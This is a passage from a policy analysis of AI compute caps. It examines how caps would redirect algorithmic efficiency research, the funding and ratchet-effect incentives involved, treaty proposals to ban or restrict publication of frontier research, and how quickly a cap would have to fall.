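Regulation has redirected invention in other fields. In *Pollution Control Innovations And The Clean Air Act Of 1990*, Popp (2001) studied scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from power plant exhaust. Before 1990, American rules required new plants to install a scrubber. Owners gained by making it cheaper to run but had little reason to make it remove more sulphur. The 1990 law created a market in pollution permits, so a plant that removed more sulphur needed fewer permits.

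Popp compared patents with the costs and performance of scrubbers at individual plants. Patents from before 1990 lowered operating costs, but there was little evidence that they improved sulphur removal. Patents from the 1990s did improve it. In both periods, inventors worked on the improvement that the rules rewarded.

The sulphur case is good evidence that regulation can change the direction of research, but weaker evidence about its speed. Removing sulphur was a well-defined engineering problem, and plant owners could still generate electricity while they worked on it. The limits on sulphur emissions did not stop anyone from testing a scrubber, whereas a compute cap restricts something that AI researchers need for the research itself.

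The comparison suggests that the definition of a cap matters. A limit on the number of chips would reward work like DeepSeek's on communication between chips and 8-bit arithmetic. A limit on training FLOP would reward methods that need fewer operations, but also methods that shift computation to steps the regulator doesn't count, such as generating synthetic data or letting a trained model reason for longer. Some of what looked like rapid algorithmic progress under such a limit would come from this uncounted compute.

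### Whether the new methods would work at larger scale

Redirecting research toward efficiency could also change what happens when a cap ends. Suppose governments hold training runs at 10^24 FLOP for five years while efficiency improves threefold a year, and then allow 10^26. If every improvement works equally well in larger runs, the first new run will match a run of about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP using the old methods. If only half of the improvement carries over, measured on a logarithmic scale, it will match one of about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

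Methods developed under a cap may or may not work at larger scales. Muon was first developed on tiny models and later used to train some of the largest. But a developer that never expects to exceed 10^24 FLOP has no reason to reject a method that fails at 10^26, and the easiest remaining gains may be those that earlier researchers passed over because they did not scale. In that case, s could stay high during the cap, but the jump after the cap ended could be smaller than the yearly rate suggests.

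Developers might not realise the whole jump at once. Stein-Perlman's essay for AI Impacts argues that a training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the laboratory had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by Jeffrey Heninger for AI Impacts, reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for a pause with an outside cause followed by a rapid return to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963 and then rose quickly once drivers could get jet engines. Even that rise soon ended and did not quite reach the old trend.

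Heninger also argues that a pause in AI would slow the improvement of AI chips, because their makers would lose major customers. This slowdown would make a jump from better hardware less likely. The argument applies less well to algorithms, because a cap might increase demand for better ones, provided that somebody still paid for the research. Stein-Perlman recommends that governments decide in advance what will follow a ceiling on training compute, and suggests raising the ceiling gradually. Developers and regulators could then see which methods still worked at each new size before anyone used them in the largest runs.

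## Who would pay for algorithmic research under a cap

Researchers who turn to efficiency under a cap would still need salaries and chips. Today, better models attract customers and investors, whose money developers spend on the research that produces the next model. A cap would reduce this funding wherever it stopped the next model from being better. How much would remain depends on how much of today's funding is a bet on future models, and on how much a company could still earn from the efficiency gains it finds.

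### The loop in late 2026

AI companies' revenue responds quickly to the quality of their models. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits demand for its newer models and its business products. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% to $16.8 billion in the same quarter, and the company's figures imply that it had grown about 2.5-fold in the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in his commentary on Anthropic's share prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the 45% growth poor and thinks the main reason is that Anthropic's models had fallen behind for a while.

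OpenAI still spends about two dollars for each dollar it earns. Its operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Earlier in the year, it expected to burn $218 billion in cash between 2026 and 2029, according to Sherwood News. Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. In the first half of 2026, it had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It spent $8.9 billion on compute in those six months. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

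The table sets spending on R&D compute against revenue, using Epoch AI's figures for 2025.

| Developer and period | Revenue | R&D compute | R&D compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $6.80 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $2.70 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $0.91 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | More than $4.4 billion | More than $0.27 |

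If a cap had frightened investors away in 2025, Z.ai would have lost nearly all its research money, whereas Anthropic could now pay for a good deal of research out of sales. Anthropic also had $131 billion in hand, by Mowshowitz's account. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts that spending at nearly $10 billion a quarter, so the money would cover more than three years of compute at the current rate. However, Anthropic has also committed to buy compute worth up to $567 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), or roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Under a tight cap, it might owe money for chips that it could not use for research.

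Much of what investors are paying for is models that don't exist yet. PitchBook (2026) calculates that to justify its mid-2026 valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, seven to ten times its annualised revenue at the time of the valuation. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which is about 31 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Recent growth gives these valuations some support. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, estimate that the two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August. But investors would presumably pay far less for a company that could never sell a better model than it has now.

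Losing some of this money might not slow research at first. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's case to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. A cap on R&D compute would also make research cheaper. If governments had limited Anthropic to a tenth of the R&D compute it used in 2025, it would have spent $410 million on that compute. Revenue from its current customers could easily cover research on that scale.

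It is less clear whether they would keep paying enough. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* points out that company-level caps constrain the leading companies and let others catch up. Once several companies sell equally good models, competition pushes prices towards the cost of serving them, which leaves a smaller margin to pay for research. The Straits Times already describes OpenAI's price cuts as aggressive.

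### What it is worth to halve compute needs

Suppose a developer discovers a method that halves the compute needed for any capability. The table compares the discovery's value without a cap, under a fixed cap, and under a cap that governments lower to cancel the gain, again assuming a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $500 million.

| | No cap | Fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap cut to 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
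| Cost of a run before the discovery | $500 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Saving if the developer keeps the same capability | $250 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Best model with the new method, in FLOP needed by the old one | 2 × 10^26 for the same money | 2 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Best new model for rivals using the old method | 2 × 10^26 for another $500 million | 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 |

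Without a cap, the developer could save the $250 million, but it would more likely spend the same amount to train a better model. The industry as a whole behaves this way. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that more efficient chips and software keep making compute cheaper, but use grows so fast that total spending still rises. The discovery's value is limited, though, because a rival that can find the chips can match it by spending another $500 million.

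Under a fixed cap, a rival can't legally match a more efficient training method by using more compute. The method saves its discoverer little on training, but it is worth whatever customers will pay for a better model that nobody else can offer, for as long as it stays secret. A single efficiency gain could therefore be worth more under a fixed cap than it is today, even if the whole industry earns less.

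If governments lower the cap to match, the developer's best new model is only as good as its old one. The $2.5 million saving then gives the developer little reason to do research, since it can skip the new run and customers can keep using the old model. It might still train a new one to add recent knowledge or to make each answer cheaper. By the Chinchilla rule, a run with half the compute has about 71% as many parameters, so serving the model takes about 29% less computation. Anthropic spent at most about $3 billion on serving in the first half of 2026, and a cut of that size would have saved up to $870 million. A method that halves the training text without changing the model's size would save nothing on serving.

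The bottom row of the table shows another reason to continue research. A limit that applies to everyone also restricts developers who don't have the new method, so their next models get worse. The discoverer gains a lead even though its own models don't improve, and a developer that gives up research while others continue will fall behind. This incentive disappears if the method spreads immediately, or if governments set a separate limit for each company based on its efficiency. It is also weaker while everyone's older models remain on sale.

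Developers might spend the money they save on chips on more researchers, but researchers achieve less when chips are scarce. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. With a tenfold cut in compute, an extra researcher adds only about 35% (10^−0.45) as much progress as before. Hiring at the old wage would then be justified only if each unit of progress became about 2.8 times as valuable, which could well happen under a fixed cap but seems much less likely under a cap that cancels every gain.

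### The ratchet effect

Soviet factory managers faced a similar problem. A manager who beat this year's plan could expect a higher target next year, so many took care not to beat it by much. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman's 1980 paper *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* models a manager who earns a bonus for output above a target, while the planner raises the next target by a fraction λ of the excess. If the manager discounts future bonuses at a yearly rate r, extra output is worth only

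r / (r + λ)

of what it would be worth if success never changed the target.

The same fraction applies to a cap that governments adjust to measured efficiency. Suppose a discovery gives a developer an advantage of 1, on a logarithmic scale, and each year governments cancel a share λ of whatever remains. The advantage is 1 in the first year, 1−λ in the second, (1−λ)² in the third and so on. Discounted at a rate r, these add up to (1+r)/(r+λ), compared with (1+r)/r for a permanent advantage. Dividing the first by the second gives r/(r+λ), which is Weitzman's fraction.

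| Share of the remaining gain cancelled each year (λ) | Value left at a discount rate of 10% | Value left at a discount rate of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29% | 80% |
| 50% | 17% | 67% |
| 100%, a year after the discovery | 9% | 50% |

The high discount rate may be more realistic for AI. If rivals copy most discoveries within a year or two, a developer doesn't expect to profit from them for long, so it loses less when a cap takes away the gains after a year. For the ratchet to discourage research, governments would have to react to new discoveries within months.

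A developer can also do the research and hide the result. Later economists, notably Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole in 1988, studied regulators who cannot promise to ignore what they learn about a firm. Under such a regulator, an efficient firm has reason to pass itself off as inefficient. A developer under an adjustable cap might keep its best method for internal use and release models that the old method could have produced. Measured progress would slow more than real progress, and governments would leave the cap too high.

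Inspectors would have trouble telling the difference. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an unusually well-informed attempt to judge how fast one company's research was moving. Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain. Anthropic then removed most of the key evidence from the published version, saying it could help other developers. A regulator with legal powers could demand the same access, but it would still have to interpret the evidence, and might have to do so without the cooperation Anthropic gave METR.

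Governments could reduce the incentive to hide algorithmic progress by basing each company's limit on the efficiency of the others, so that a company's own discovery doesn't tighten its own limit. Andrei Shleifer proposed this method, called yardstick competition, for regulated monopolies in 1985. Other kinds of competition seem to help too. In a laboratory experiment that Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval published in 2011, workers held back when good performance would count against them later, but hardly at all once there was competition in the labour market. A handful of frontier developers under a worldwide cap might compete less than the participants in the experiment did, and could agree to report slow progress.

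The other remedy is for governments to fix a schedule in advance. When Britain privatised its telephone company in 1984, the government let the company raise its regulated prices each year by three percentage points less than inflation, for five years. The company kept any further savings, which gave it a strong reason to look for them. British regulators wanted that effect, but governments trying to stop AI capabilities from advancing want roughly the opposite. They might welcome a ratchet that discourages research if it didn't also encourage developers to hide their progress. A fixed schedule would let developers report progress honestly with little to lose, but it would also give them a strong incentive to do more research.

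Calero suggests a path of this kind, in which an authority forecasts progress and the restrictions tighten or loosen by default unless somebody overrides them. If developers expect governments to use the override whenever progress beats the forecast, the ratchet returns, but forecast errors build up if governments never use it. For example, if the schedule assumes a threefold yearly gain and the real gain is fourfold, the best permitted model after five years would be equivalent to one with about 4.2 times the intended compute.

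### How research follows expected markets

The best evidence on how much research depends on expected sales comes from medicine. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn studied how drug development responded to the ageing of the American population, which enlarged the market for some kinds of drug and shrank it for others. Drug companies did not cause these changes, so a link between market size and new drugs is more likely to reflect the market's effect on research than the reverse. Acemoglu and Linn estimated that a 1% increase in the potential market for a kind of drug led to 4% to 6% more new drugs of that kind.

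Later estimates are much lower. Pierre Dubois and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), found that a 1% larger expected market brought only about 0.23% more new drugs. If a cap held Anthropic's revenue at its mid-2026 rate instead of letting it grow seven- to tenfold by 2030, the lower estimate would imply roughly 40% fewer innovations. The higher one would imply almost none, but Acemoglu and Linn studied much smaller changes in market size, so their estimate is unreliable for one this large.

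Even the 40% is only a rough guide. Revenue probably would not freeze, because many people and companies have yet to adopt existing models. Both studies also compare kinds of drug within one industry, where a company can easily move money from one kind to another. If a cap shrank the prospects of AI as a whole, developers would have fewer places to move their money, though investors could still put theirs into other industries. Still, the drug studies make it hard to believe that efficiency research would continue at full strength regardless of its market.

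### Money with other motives

Governments might pay where investors would not. Armed forces would value a model that did more within the permitted compute, especially if they suspected rivals of working on one. DARPA, the American military's research agency, spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993, when commercial returns were still uncertain. Anthropic now spends nearly ten times that on compute in a quarter, so public budgets would have to grow enormously to replace private ones, though capped research would be so much cheaper that they might not need to replace them in full. But a government that funded this research would be undermining a treaty it had signed to stop capabilities from advancing, so it would perhaps be more likely to do so through secret military programmes than open ones.

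Competition on price would keep some commercial research going even if no model could improve. Most of it would aim to make models cheaper to run, and only some of that work would also reduce the compute needed to train them. A smaller model that matches a larger one usually does both. Faster software for answering questions makes models cheaper to run but doesn't reduce training compute, so it would not oblige governments to lower a training cap.

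Academics and hobbyists, such as the inventors of Muon, depend least on the loop. Those who do this research for interest or reputation would continue under a cap, and demand for some of their results might grow. But they rely on companies for open models and for money to test their ideas at larger scales. Companies also produced most of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue.

Investors might also fund research in the hope that governments will lift the cap. Suppose a method would be worth $250 million on the day the cap ends, and investors discount at 10% a year. If they see a 10% chance each year that the cap will end, the method is worth about half that amount today. If they see a 2% chance, it is worth about a sixth. This assumes that the developer can keep the method secret and that nobody finds a better one before the cap ends, which is doubtful over the average wait of ten years in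 the first case and very doubtful over the fifty years in the second. A pause that everyone expects to be short would therefore preserve much more private research than a treaty that looks permanent, though developers might delay the work until they expected the cap to end soon.

### Weaker demand for chips

Slower growth in capabilities would also affect chip makers. Like Heninger, Calero expects weaker demand to slow hardware progress, for instance under a five-year cap on R&D compute, and adds that chip makers learn to improve by producing in volume. Slower hardware progress would not reduce how fast a cap counted in FLOP has to fall. But both permitted and forbidden training runs would get cheaper more slowly, which would make secret training harder to afford. A cap on the number of chips would also loosen more slowly.

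Calero is not confident of this, partly because AI companies are already short of compute, so demand could fall some way before it dropped below supply. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so a cap on their research would leave many other buyers. But those buyers also depend on outside money. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that five of the largest data-centre builders, including Microsoft and Amazon, were on course by the third quarter of 2026 to invest more than their operations brought in. If lenders began to doubt that models would keep improving, orders for chips could fall well before any cap had lasted five years.

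## Restricting research and publication alongside compute

Funding for efficiency research would shrink much faster if governments made the research itself illegal. Scher and colleagues have drafted the most detailed plan for doing so, in the form of a treaty. They doubt that a compute limit would stay effective by itself, because of steady efficiency gains, sudden breakthroughs and possible new approaches to AI that need far less compute. They think researchers could find much better methods, because today's models need far more data to learn than people do.

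### What the treaty would prohibit

Besides banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty would require the developer of any run above 10^22 FLOP to show inspectors its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an official list. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Governments can't stop people from using the many that anyone can download, but they could prevent large modifications to them.

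Article VIII restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. It exempts work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, unless that work advances general abilities. An international office would decide which restricted research could continue under monitoring and which had to stop. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish anything the office prohibited.

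Much would depend on how that office interpreted the text, which covers training methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed. A single 5% improvement would presumably be legal, but twenty of them would compound to a factor of about 2.7.

### Checking that researchers comply

Scher and colleagues arrive at their estimate of thousands or tens of thousands of capable researchers by comparing several groups.

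| Group | Rough size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The estimate seems reasonable for research on very large models, but it may be too low for small-scale work. Muon, for example, came out of a public contest run on eight chips, which many of the people counted in the last row could have entered.

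Inspectors would interview people who used to do restricted research, track their employment, and station auditors inside high-risk companies. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad. If one country suspected another of hiding a site, it could request an inspection. If the treaty's governing council agreed by consensus, the host would have 24 hours to grant access. The United States and China would both sit on the council, so either could presumably block an inspection of its own sites.

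*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible verification methods and says that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work will probably be the best ways to find secret projects. As a model for rewarding informants, it cites the American securities regulator, which gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher (2025) presented an earlier draft of the treaty in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, calling verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points and describing the proposed methods as a "kitchen sink approach".

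The list of approved methods may matter more than the search for offenders. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* offers no way to find every cluster of eight H100s, which is enough hardware for about half the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. But a researcher who discovered a better method on such a cluster couldn't openly use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP, because inspectors would see that it wasn't on the list. A run of 10^22 FLOP could match an approved run of 10^24 only if the new method were 100 times as efficient as the approved ones. At the usual threefold yearly gain, that would take a little over four years. Someone also willing to break the training limits could match the approved run sooner, since Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years.

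### How much a ban would slow progress

Nobody has measured how much such limits would slow algorithmic progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives the closest thing to an estimate, an informal figure that it calls speculative. It says effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. If progress is proportional to effort, the surviving share s would be between 0.01 and 0.1. If researchers duplicate enough of one another's work that λ in Whitfill and Wu's formula is 0.5, s would be between 0.1 and about 0.32.

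The effect of restricting research would depend heavily on who continued it anyway. Employees of large companies would probably stop first. Those who continued might include well-funded governments, whose work could matter a lot even if there were few of them.

A research ban would add most to a compute cap by stopping research the cap would still allow, such as small experiments and the filtering of training text. This research would also be the hardest for inspectors to detect, so the ban would depend largely on researchers' willingness to obey it.

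### Closing publication without banning the work

Governments could instead let companies continue their research but forbid them to publish it. Companies would make more discoveries than under a ban on research, but fewer developers could use each one than if it were published.

DeepSeek borrowed 12 innovations for its V3 model. If nobody else had published, it would have had to find them itself or do without them. If Google DeepMind had kept the Chinchilla correction secret, rivals using the old rule would have wasted most of the compute in their largest runs. Secrecy would also lead companies to repeat one another's experiments, which would hurt them more under a cap on R&D compute. Secrecy would set back the best permitted model least, because that model would come from whichever company had the best secrets.

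Many companies already publish little. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study of 317 private AI companies worth over $1 billion each. More than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where companies often describe their models. Companies also try to control what outsiders reveal. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a significant say over what evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets. A legal ban on publication would therefore change less now than in 2017, when Google published the transformer.

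### How much efficiency developers share

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the efficiency gains that all developers share from those particular to one. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning:

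ln(y/(1−y)) = constant + β log C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the score, adjusted for guessing, and C is training compute. The period effect is the same for every developer, so it represents shared progress. Dividing an effect by β converts it to orders of magnitude of compute. For the last of three periods, the effect is 0.692 and β is 0.789, so shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5.

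The factor of 7.5 comes to roughly 3.5 times a year between the midpoints of the first and last periods, close to the usual estimates. But the effect for the middle period was already 0.702, so the equation shows no shared gain after that. Growing secrecy, a different mix of models, or error could explain this. The factor of 7.5 may therefore not represent a steady rate.

Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Even within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. The same conversion gives about 10 for OpenAI and about 7 for Alibaba's Qwen team, which releases many of its models openly. OpenAI's figure is so uncertain that its advantage over small developers could be zero. The study therefore offers little evidence that the most secretive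 companies have the most valuable secrets.

Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models as part of the "secret sauce", though it isn't secret knowledge. The two developers with the highest figures, Microsoft and Nvidia, have both used larger models to help make small ones. This affects one of the study's main results, a 50-fold fall in the compute needed for a score of 15%. The fall ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Nvidia made that model by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the result on 94 billion tokens. The retraining alone would take about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, so the study's figure seems to leave out the compute for the original model.

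Shared progress and developers' own advantages contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall, but this doesn't mean that closing publication would halve progress. The comparison starts with a Google model and ends with an Nvidia one, and the equation holds each company's advantage constant, so it can't show how fast either company would have improved alone. Some of the shared progress may also come from companies making the same discovery independently.

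Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. They use outside guesses of the training compute for the largest closed models, including one of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which looks high. Leaving those models out did not change the general result.

### How quickly methods spread despite secrecy

Companies have copied important advances within months, even when little about them was published. Other reasoning models soon followed OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek's took about a tenth as much training compute as o1. Epoch AI also describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

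Employees take methods with them when they change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that trade secret law doesn't cover a worker's general skill and experience, and that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Copying still takes money and time. Epoch AI reasons that MiniMax and Z.ai would be unlikely to spend so much on experiments if they could simply take finished methods from the leading companies. A company that copies a method may also need about three months for a new training run.

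These cases probably overstate how fast methods would spread if governments enforced secrecy. OpenAI had released o1, so everyone knew it worked and could study its answers. A company that used a new method only internally would reveal much less to rivals. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) says secrecy could slow smaller developers substantially, but predicts that they will keep catching up in the long run unless shared progress stops altogether.

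### What happened in other restricted fields

Scher and colleagues cite several earlier restrictions on research, but don't examine how they affected its pace. One is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it existed, whoever produced it. Physicists had begun to withhold papers on fission in 1940. One withheld result showed that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a misleading result from impure graphite and relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much this delayed them. Secrecy could also reveal a programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

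The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its first bomb in August 1949. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. The 1946 act also cut off Britain, which did not test a bomb until 1952 even though its scientists had worked on the American one. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked young physicists without access to secrets to design a bomb from published sources, and within three years they had a credible design. Secrecy seems to have delayed other countries by a few years at most, and it did not stop the American programme from testing a fusion device in 1952. The difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium probably held most countries back more than missing knowledge did, and a shortage of chips might hold back a secret AI project in the same way.

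Governments had less success with cryptography. In 1973 a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency worked out a practical form of public-key encryption, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The agency kept it secret, but researchers at MIT invented the same method independently and published it in 1977. American officials then imposed secrecy orders on some patent applications and treated strong encryption as a weapon under export law until 1996. Academic research grew anyway, because it needed little more than mathematics and ordinary computers. The export rules slowed the use of cryptography more than its discovery, because software sold abroad often had to use keys short enough to break. Like cryptography, small-scale AI research needs little equipment.

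In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists largely complied, and safety rules replaced the pause after a conference at Asilomar in California the next year. Some researchers then made progress by avoiding the rules. In 1978, a Harvard team trying to produce human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England because it was using a natural human gene. The company Genentech and its partners built the gene chemically, which the rules restricted much less, and succeeded first.

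None of these cases shows how fast the field would have moved without restrictions, so none gives a value for s. The nuclear and cryptographic cases are also mostly about secrecy, so they are weaker evidence about a ban on the research itself.

### Objections to banning research

Researchers who moved to uncooperative countries, as Barnett fears, would still need chips there, and the treaty would restrict chip sales to countries outside it. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists. Scher suggests borrowing the methods governments use to stop intelligence staff from defecting. This might work, but it would restrict the freedom of people who have done nothing wrong.

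Secret state programmes are a harder problem. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, then expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. This supports Scher and colleagues' reliance on whistleblowers, but suggests that a whistleblower might come forward too late. Barnett replies that few people can advance frontier AI, so others might notice if a government recruited them.

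How long countries could tolerate this risk depends partly on compute. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between rival powers. As available compute grows, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves other countries less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation can be sustained for about 19 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32. The treaty would let its council limit chip production, which should slow the growth in compute and so help cooperation last longer.

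It would also be hard to separate forbidden research from useful work. The transformer was first built for translation and residual networks for image recognition, so an exemption for particular applications might have allowed both. If the office had refused them, people would have lost better translation and image recognition too. The list of approved methods could keep a new invention out of large runs while the office studied it, but researchers could still use it in small runs.

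The treaty's opponents could fairly say that it threatens liberty as well as science. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers monitoring researchers' computers and punishing offenders with prison, and warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression. American law on restricting publication is also unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled. A later challenge to controls on cryptography did not reach the Court either. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence could give a handful of people unrivalled power, which would endanger liberty more than inspections would. That reply will mainly persuade readers who think superintelligence is likely soon.

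If AI systems can do the research themselves, interviews and employment records lose much of their value. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than people, though monitoring them raises fewer legal objections. It suggests limiting code to 5% of a new model's training data and letting chips run only approved models. Neither measure would control capable models that people had already downloaded and could run on unmonitored chips. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious that existing systems could advance research much by themselves. By April 2026, in most comparisons, Anthropic's best model was making better research decisions than people.

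## What each view implies for how fast a cap must fall

If research limits left only a tenth of normal algorithmic progress, governments could lower a compute cap very slowly. If a cap did nothing to slow research, they would have to lower it as fast as algorithms improve today. The surviving share, s, covers both cases. With normal algorithmic progress of a factor g a year, the required decline rate is

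g^s,

and a cap that starts at K must stand at K/g^(st) after t years. The table applies this to a limit of 10^24 FLOP, with g at the usual estimate of 3 and at Anson Ho's best guess of 10.

| Surviving share, s | Yearly cut if g is 3 | Limit after five years | Yearly cut if g is 10 | Limit after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 4 × 10^21 | 10 times | 10^19 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 times | 6 × 10^22 | 3.2 times | 3 × 10^21 |
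| 0.3 | 1.39 times | 2 × 10^23 | 2 times | 3 × 10^22 |
| 0.1 | 1.12 times | 6 × 10^23 | 1.26 times | 3 × 10^23 |

The first row roughly matches the view that efficiency research would continue at small scale. The second or third roughly matches the view that a cap would slow progress a great deal. The last row uses the upper end of the speculative estimate for a ban on research.

Halving s doubles the time a cap stays enforceable. If g is 3, governments would have to lower a 16-chip limit to one chip within 2.5 years when s is 1, 5 years when s is 0.5, and 25 years when s is 0.1. If g is 10, each of these times is less than half as long.

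An error in g can therefore matter as much as an error in s. A cap that halves progress when g is 10 has to fall slightly faster than one that has no effect on progress when g is 3. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of the yearly rate by nearly an order of magnitude. Even if everyone agreed that s was 0.5, the cap would have to fall by a factor of between 1.4 and 6 each year, depending on where g lies in Whitfill and colleagues' 95% interval.

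Governments could instead set a cap very low and leave it there. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, guesses that heavy limits on the supply of compute would often give a delay of 15 to 30 years, during which algorithmic progress would slow but not stop. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods and the cap stays at 10^24. Algorithms would then have to become 10,000 times as efficient before anyone could legally train it. For that to take 15 to 30 years, s would have to be between 0.28 and 0.56 if g is 3, or between 0.13 and 0.27 if g is 10. The guess is therefore much too optimistic unless a cap slows research a great deal.

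In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero would rather let capability rise slowly than hold it still, so that society can prepare while it learns more about the risks. If governments allow the effective compute behind the best model to grow by a factor r each year, they must multiply the cap by r/g^s each year. If r is 2 and g is 3, the cap could rise by 15% a year when s is 0.5, but would have to fall by a third a year when s is 1.

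### Stopping the growth of compute

The AI Futures Model provides one of the few calculated estimates of how s would change over time. The AI Futures Project built it to forecast milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI system that can replace a developer's entire coding staff. In 2026 one of the model's developers used an unpublished version to simulate what would happen if experiment compute and training compute both stopped growing. The simulation used the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors.

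| When compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

The developer then reconstructed the 2027 result by hand. Experiment compute was growing about threefold a year and human labour about twofold, and in the model, both growth rates slow by 2030. Ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, while a hundred times as much labour raises it only about threefold. Growth in compute therefore adds roughly 40% to research effort each year, and growth in labour roughly 15%. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in effort, so about 30% of that growth would continue if compute stopped growing.

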